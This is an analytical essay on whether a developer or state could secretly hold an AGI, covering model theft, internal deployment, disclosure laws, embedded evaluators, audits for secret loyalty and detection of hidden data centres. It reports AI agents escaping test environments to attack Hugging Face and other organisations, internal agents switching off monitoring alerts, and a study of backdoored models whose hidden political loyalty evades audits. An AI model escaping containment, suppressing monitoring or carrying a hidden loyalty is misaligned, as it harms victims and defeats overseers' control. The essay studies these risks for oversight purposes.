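Rivals catch up today partly by copying. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. But rivals can only copy a model this way if they can use it, so imitation would help them least if a company kept its best model for its own research, which is the case Cotra fears most.

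One remedy she proposes is to make companies sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself, though it would also put the most dangerous abilities on sale. She also wants developers to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. This would not shorten the leader's lead, but it would limit what the leader could do with it. An outside body would have to check that companies complied with either rule.

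A model could be stolen even if nobody outside the company can use it. Its weights may fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access to the files can easily copy them. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, set out five levels of security for AI models, the highest of which is meant to stop the world's best spy agencies. Such an agency may have more than a thousand people working on cyber-espionage, and it can hack the developer, recruit its employees, tamper with its hardware, or study a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. In his podcast interview with Patel, Christiano said frontier developers' security was not strong enough. If one of them built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, he thought there was a good chance that the AI or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen.

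A thief gets only a copy of the AI as it was on the day of the theft. At ten times today's speed, a copy one month old would be 12.5 points behind. A thief with enough chips could use it to start its own research loop and stay one month behind instead of three. But Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, so they could run far fewer copies than the leader. Theft is also an unpleasant safeguard because it would probably give the AI to a powerful state, and the fear of it gives the leader a reason to hurry.

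People carry knowledge between companies too, and a developer that tried to stop this could lose its staff. In 2025, Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so strict background checks could exclude many of the people a secret American project most wanted. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replied that the strictest rules need only apply to the small groups who work directly on the most capable models. Those groups could shrink further if AI does most of the research. Fewer people would then know how the latest model works, and a rival would gain less by hiring one of them.

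Physical limits are probably harder to escape. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or helps to produce more chips. A developer can run the software loop on computers it already has. The other two depend on factories that take years to build and on suppliers that also sell to its rivals. Local opposition slows construction further. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such limits would slow both the leader and everyone behind it, so they do more to prevent a large lead than to close an existing one.

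The remaining check is the state, which could seize a company's computers, take control of its models or arrest its managers. In a comment on Cotra's article, the writer Linch thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering its government. The executive branch might then decide when to release models and what principles to train them on. That would stop the company but could give sole control to a president, which is closer to where most of the danger lies on nonplus's figures. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs regard the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks will appear. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Anthropic's chief executive told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.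 He would prefer some form of oversight by a group of democratic governments, but admitted that this would take years to set up.

If a company had a three-month lead, officials wouldn't have years to respond. They would have to learn what the company had, believe it and agree on a response before the company could use its advantage against them. By comparison, New York's AI safety law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

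## Would outsiders learn of an AGI that its developer kept to itself?

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it did not release, known publicly only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. All three are better than any model the public has seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). Outsiders got their first detailed account of them on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

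METR reported that Anthropic's AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so these models probably weren't AGI by the more demanding definitions. But Anthropic could have kept an AGI to itself in the same way, since METR was there only because Anthropic had invited it.

### Use without release

Internal deployment means a developer using a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI models deceive people, tried to start a debate about the practice with *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Its researchers admitted that they knew little about how companies used their internal models, and they considered that ignorance a problem in itself.

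Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how internal use differs from a public service. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can also let a model read the company's code, run programs on its servers and start training runs. Because no customers depend on a fixed version, the company can keep changing an internal model, and an inspector who tested it might know little about the version in use two months later.

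Most product regulation begins when a company sells something. That makes sense for cars, which don't endanger the public while they sit in the factory, but an AI can help to design its successor or advise the chief executive on how to outmanoeuvre a government even if the company never releases it.

A release also gives outsiders evidence, because customers complain, researchers run tests and rivals compare results. Internal use produces none of this. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because regulators can't demand information about a system unless they already know enough to ask. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 has this weakness. It would let officials request a developer's code, data and weights, but they could enforce its rules only against systems released to outsiders. A rule like that gives a developer a small extra reason not to release its best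 model.

Three cases from 2026 show how outsiders learn of such models today. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Outsiders knew the model existed because Anthropic announced it and the partners used it. With a restricted release, at least some people outside the company know about the model.

Outsiders had less evidence about OpenAI's mathematics model. TNW reported that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't test the model, count its failed attempts or find out how long OpenAI had been using it. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the model, it could have kept the manuscripts private.

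The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That was probably the right decision, but a law that applies to models only once they are released would never cover a shelved model, however much the company used it in its own research.

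### Signals, and how they mislead

The best evidence of a hidden capability would be the developer's own test results. Using Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the released models could have concluded that progress was ordinary apart from a single jump at Mythos. The scores for the unreleased models rule that out.

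Even with this access, METR couldn't give a precise estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tests had clear answers, unlike much real work. A company can also get more out of a model than its test scores suggest by running it with far more compute than customers use. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, loosely puts the difference at 10,000-fold.

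Another possible signal is the share of its compute that a developer uses internally. If its AI became an excellent researcher, the developer would want to run as many copies as it could. But the share also rises when staff leave coding agents running all night, and a more efficient model might do the same research with fewer chips. The figures can also sound more dramatic than they are. If the share of its compute that OpenAI uses for AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months, it must have started at 1% or less.

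Research output per employee is harder to interpret because companies tend to count whatever is easy to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed what this meant for research, and a commenter on his post sensibly cautioned that easier coding lets a team try more ideas, but the team may still find good ones about as often as before.

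People's estimates of their own productivity are even less reliable. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, yet by METR's estimate Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An outsider who heard only the 12-fold figure would be badly misled. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report. METR saw problems with the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and thought the results were little evidence about the level of risk.

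Outsiders could also watch a company's products and hiring. A developer with AGI might suddenly launch good products in several unrelated industries, or stop recruiting researchers. But companies also stop recruiting when money is short, and a burst of launches may just be a response to a competitor. A developer that wanted secrecy could also easily suppress these signals by hiring as usual and releasing modest upgrades every few months.

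That leaves the staff, who know the most. According to thezvi, employees had been warning for some time about what they saw inside the companies, and he was surprised that so many people found METR's results surprising. Outsiders have a reason to discount such warnings, since employees often own shares and talk of astonishing progress can raise the share price. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out.

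Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting what they know.

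### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that the models had reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed. The table combines the dates in the companies' disclosures with the dates of two unreleased Anthropic models.

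| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, and 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 2 | July | At once | 5 November, from METR |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 4 | September or October | At once | 5 November, from METR |

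OpenAI says it discovered that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has yet tested these claims.

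More admissions followed the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One company's disclosure probably made it easier, or more urgent, for others to check their own records. If so, some incidents would have stayed hidden longer without that first disclosure.

The Hugging Face attack came to light within days because it had a victim with good security staff. Anthropic's break-ins had victims too, but the earliest still took about three months to become public. A model that only excelled at AI research would have no victim, so nobody outside would have a reason to investigate, and the secret would last until the company revealed it or an employee talked. More than three months passed between the end of Model 2's training and METR's publication. That is as long as the lead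 that Daniel Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to have when it automated its research.

The incidents also suggest that a developer may not fully understand what its own AI is doing. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Three outside investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, had six days on site to examine the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

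### Who has a right to know

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly cover internal use and require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of its risks, but Kwon and Casper find many gaps in these duties. Neither law defines how "extensively" a developer must use a model before the duty applies, or which changes require a new disclosure between reports. The states receive a confidential summary without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check it. New York will also require developers to register, so officials will know which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have.

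Both laws require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a breakthrough that harms nobody isn't an incident. A summary of catastrophic risks doesn't have to mention that the developer is six months ahead of everyone else, either. A company could therefore obey both laws while holding an AGI that the public had never heard of.

In Europe, the AI Act appears to cover an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. Developers must reassess a model if its abilities change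 materially, but they decide themselves what counts as material.

A state can also investigate. California investigated OpenAI before suing it and accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. California knew that there had been an attack and roughly when, whereas an official who only suspected that a company had an unusually good model would have much less to ask about.

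Whistleblower laws are meant to help in such cases. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company if they reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger. New York's law has no such protection, according to Kwon and Casper. SB 53 would help a safety researcher who saw the company preparing something reckless, but it would do little for an engineer in another department who knew only that the internal model was remarkably capable. It also doesn't cover talking to an outside evaluator, which two of the people OpenAI fired believe is why they lost their jobs.

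### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei made a voluntary pledge to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman soon made the same voluntary pledge for OpenAI. At the end of the month, several large AI companies signed a White House document, also voluntary, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

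Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

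Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business that is new to the role and owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

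OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

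OpenAI accepted these useful projects voluntarily, but they give assessors far less access than employees have. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That requirement probably won't reassure a nervous whistleblower. OpenAI says that the industry has no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

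For sole control, the bigger problem is that none of the four assessors has the task of finding out how capable OpenAI's best internal model is compared with what rivals have. OpenAI has asked them to study how models behave and how well it supervises them. Transluce will see some unreleased models, but it may not share results about internal-only models with the public.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which were separate from the September pledge, are a better precedent. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

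In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. The public statement was technically defensible, so correcting it took someone with access to the private figures.

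Readers still have to trust METR. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but this secrecy also protects a developer's lead. Officials could review the full evidence without making it public, and thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

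### Looking for a secret loyalty

An inspector who gained access to an AGI would still need to find out whom it served, which is harder to test than capability. To test whether a model can hack a server, the inspector can give it one to hack, and a single success proves that it can. But a secretly loyal model may behave perfectly until a particular person's interests are at stake. The inspector has to guess who that person is and what would make the model act, and even if the model passes a hundred tests, it could still fail the next one.

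Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of an open-weight model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held suitable views. The three main versions showed the loyalty about 70% of the time with such users, at most 2.5% of the time with users who lacked those views, and at most 1% of the time when the politician was someone else.

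The researchers then audited the models with five kinds of prepared prompt, sampling 30 answers for each, and varied how much the auditor knew. The auditor detected nothing when it knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when it also knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once the auditor knew which politician was meant, the highest detection rate was 17%, from asking one of the models about its loyalty. Most of the other methods did worse, and many still detected nothing.

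Repeated questioning could make even a 17% rate useful. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 answers would expose it at least once more than 99% of the time. The original, untrained models never triggered a false alarm in these tests. In a real audit, the chief executive and the head of government would be obvious names to try first. But when the harmful examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, the best rate fell to 3%, even though the models still acted on the loyalty in more than half of suitable conversations.

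Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of training conversations for anything worrying. It found harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than before. The examples encouraged violence and sabotage, so they were fairly conspicuous. Someone who wanted a model to favour the chief executive in more ordinary decisions could probably use much blander ones. The models tested were also far smaller than frontier systems, and the auditors could not examine their internal workings, which other researchers have used to uncover hidden objectives.

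OpenAI's new assessors will have some of the access that these results suggest is needed, including relevant training data and, for Goodfire, the internals of models. But Apollo has been asked to look for models that work against their developers' intentions, and a model that the chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing what he intended. To catch such a model, an auditor would have to draw samples from all the training data without asking the company which parts were relevant.

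## Could a secret AGI project be found?

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models because the company and its location were publicly known. A government might try to hide an entire project, including the building, if it had signed a treaty limiting AI development or expected a rival to sabotage or steal the work. A company could try this too, but it would have to deceive its investors, suppliers and government, so most research on hidden projects is about states.

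### What a big cluster needs

The largest AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Anyone building one in secret has to find a building, buy the chips, supply the power, remove the heat and hire people who can keep the system working. How much of this outsiders could notice depends mostly on how small a useful cluster can be.

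An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format that is common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 then performs:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^26 FLOP (the threshold in California's law) takes about a month. The same computation would take 10,000 chips about ten months and 1,000 chips about eight years.

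The 100,000 chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts (MW). The servers around them and the network that connects them bring the total to roughly 150 MW, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP would be enough for AGI. A project also needs chips for experiments, many of which will fail, and for running the finished model. In December 2025 OpenAI was already using about 17 times as much compute as this cluster would have. A secret project with 100,000 chips would probably fall behind the open ones unless it stole a leading model or found much better methods, or everyone else had agreed to stop. But if the compute needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in three years 1,000 chips could do in three and a half months what would take them eight years now.

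### Looking from above

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how to recognise a large data centre in satellite pictures. The main halls are big, with flat and often pale roofs, and there is usually a substation nearby and a row of backup generators. A building of the same size with nothing but lorries around it is probably a warehouse. These are only rough guides, since in hot countries the substation may be indoors, and some data centres have no power plant on the site.

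Cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI's researchers estimate a building's power use by counting the cooling units and fans outside it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice their estimate.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Part of the evidence is a classifier that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

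Cooling equipment could reveal a secret data centre in a small building. Ten thousand H100 chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd. But 43% of larger buildings have one, so the same chips in a corner of a big factory might attract no attention.

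A search of a whole country would also turn up many buildings unrelated to AGI. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 large buildings, analysts would have 2,000 false leads to follow up, and more images alone might not be enough to rule them out.

Infrared images can show whether equipment is running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was fighting xAI over air pollution in Memphis, published thermal images taken from an aircraft that showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat at a site where the company had applied for permission to run 15. But the site's location was already known, and a state can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

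### Electricity, purchases and people

A training cluster runs day and night, so its electricity use is high and unusually steady. A utility can easily see a 10 MW load of this kind in its records, but it may not know what the load is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with capacities of up to 500 MW, and smelters and paper mills run continuously. Power records are more useful alongside satellite pictures, because together they can identify buildings worth visiting, such as one that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a smelter.

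The utility has to cooperate, though, and a state running a secret project may well own the utility. The project could also generate its own power, which is becoming normal for ordinary data centres. 404 Media reports that xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 site, possibly to get approval faster.

Purchasing records can reveal who is buying AI hardware. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyses thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives examples from Chinese procurement records, including a contract at Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server. But these buyers published their own records, and people running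 a secret project presumably would not.

Suppliers' records are harder for a state to suppress, especially if the suppliers are abroad. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that make them might notice an unexplained customer. Chip smuggling shows that such evidence can be extensive but incomplete. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total, so the rest may have left no public evidence.

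Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how fully outsiders can account for the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them, but it had identified the buildings that housed the chips for only 15% of all 20.2 million.

Most of the other 85% are not hidden; Epoch AI looked only for the biggest and most visible sites. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't mean having its serial number. Epoch AI works mainly from chip makers' revenue, average prices and companies' disclosures, then divides the chips among the large buyers and puts the rest in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown.

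Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Chinese owners held 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw more than a gigawatt, so a single hidden cluster of that size seems very unlikely, but the missing chips could form several smaller ones.

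Public information is also scarcest where a rival government would most want it. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its data on computing clusters covered 43% of Meta's computing power but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

A large project also needs builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Foreign intelligence agencies would try to recruit them, and the methods they might use to steal a model could also help them find a hidden project. According to AI Frontiers, a capable state can keep such an intelligence operation going for years.

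Researchers going quiet can be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. A gap in publications would be less informative today, because leading AI companies already publish little about their best methods. It would still be a strong hint if a group of well-known researchers left their jobs at the same time and stopped answering email.

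### How small is too small to find?

Koopmanschap and Barten work through how the physical evidence fades as a site shrinks. The table combines their analysis with the calculation above.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | What an outsider might notice | Chance of detection if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 1 month | A very large industrial site | Very good |
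| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 10 months | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of place on a small building | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 8 years | Chillers and a power load like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 80 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to nil |

The last column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out even a cluster of 100,000 chips, although one would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment and that the 10 MW limit for satellites comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

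Newer chips will make the 10 MW limit less useful because they do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 237 MW of power for its computers, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and projects that this ratio will fall to 0.44 kilowatts in 2028. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of about 23,000 H100s.

An AI treaty would have to track new chips, monitor declared data centres, and find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and inspectors at a declared site can check a small cluster just as well as a large one, but a small undeclared site looks like thousands of other buildings. One of the eight proposals they review would require monitoring clusters of as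 few as 16 H100s, far too small for a satellite to detect.

### Under the sea, underground or in pieces

Data centres on the seabed already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, operates a commercial site off Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They estimate this would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly two to nine hectares.

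Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea data center, since submarine cables already carry far more electricity than it would need and the sea is cold. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour. Many of the fixes are simple when a technician can reach the hardware, such as reseating a cable, but the operator of a sealed capsule would have to route work around the fault or haul the capsule up.

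A finished underwater site would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that even a current of 0.17 metres a second would carry off enough heat to limit the change in surface temperature to about 0.3°C, which natural variation would hide. In calm inland water the surface might warm by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, so a lake would be a poor hiding place. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But a foreign navy would usually have to put the microphone inside the state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

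The site would be easiest to find during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 or 30 of them can lay the power cables this cluster would need. Satellites can track these ships, including some that have switched off their transponders, and can watch the shipyards that are able to make the capsules. Surveillance would not catch the construction if the state had laid the cables before anybody started looking, but maintenance ships might still reveal the site later.

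Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret project is less likely to be hidden at sea than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. That seems right, since lorries and staff can come and go at a factory without attracting attention, and engineers can fix a broken cable there in minutes. The study is useful mainly because it rules out the exotic worry of a project at sea and leaves the more mundane and more serious worry of one on land.

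A state might also divide the work between many sites. Training usually happens in one place because the chips must constantly exchange updates, and distance slows the exchange, but researchers have been developing methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

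Spreading a secret project across many sites would hide it from satellites better than from spies. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same hardware as one cluster of 100,000, but each might look like a hospital from above. Training would be slower, though, and repairs more complicated. The project would also need more landlords, suppliers and technicians, which gives investigators more people to talk to, and the sites would have to send one another data that would stay on site in a single cluster.

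### How secret weapons programmes came to light

Governments have hidden large technical projects before. A big AI cluster resembles a nuclear programme in that it needs rare equipment, a lot of power and specialists. But it is more like a biological weapons programme in that its equipment also has ordinary uses. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a data centre can serve a chatbot or train an AGI.

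| Programme | Began | When outsiders got firm evidence | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | About 1973 | 1989 | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, inspections and a defector |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Mid-1980s | 1995 | Suppliers' records of imported growth medium, then a defector |
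| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group announced its location |
| Syrian reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |

Most of the evidence came from people and paperwork. Satellites mainly helped investigators confirm earlier reports or decide where to go next.

The Soviet case is the most worrying. The programme employed tens of thousands of people while the Soviet Union belonged to a treaty banning such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Outsiders knew about the deaths but could not agree on what they meant until the scientist defected a decade later.

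Inspections had not been enough in Iraq either. Before the 1991 war, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked only what Iraq had declared. Secret work went on in other buildings on the same site.

The table leaves out programmes that nobody has found, so it may make detection look easier than it is. It may also overstate how long detection took, because intelligence agencies sometimes know about a site long before they say so. For example, American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, after their agencies had been watching it for some time.

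Even so, the delays are long by the standards of AI. The fastest exposure in the table took about two years. xAI says that in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 122 days, inside a former appliance factory in Memphis. With another month to perform 10^26 FLOP, a comparable project could go from an empty factory to a large finished model in about five months. A secret project would probably take longer, since it would have to gather its chips quietly, and that period is likely to be the best chance to catch it. Once the model is trained, its owner could copy the weights to another site, so destroying the building might not end the project. Copying a bomb design would help much less, because the owner would still need uranium.

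### What a located site does not reveal

The Syrian reactor shows that people can see a building without knowing what it is for. American officials later said that they had found it in satellite images, but were sure it was a reactor only after they obtained photographs from inside. Its builders had disguised the outside.

A data centre needs no disguise to hide its chips from satellites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers quoted by FAS, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building, or how much power they use. FAS agrees that satellites can't see the chips, but it is more optimistic about using images to assess power and construction. It found that they could expose differences between what companies had announced and what they had built in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis.

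Knowing which chips a data centre holds would not reveal what they are used for. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because some rental agreements are secret. The chips exchange most of their training data on a network inside the building, so outsiders can't easily intercept it. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the work from power use alone if a government was trying to disguise it, even though different kinds of work use electricity in different patterns.

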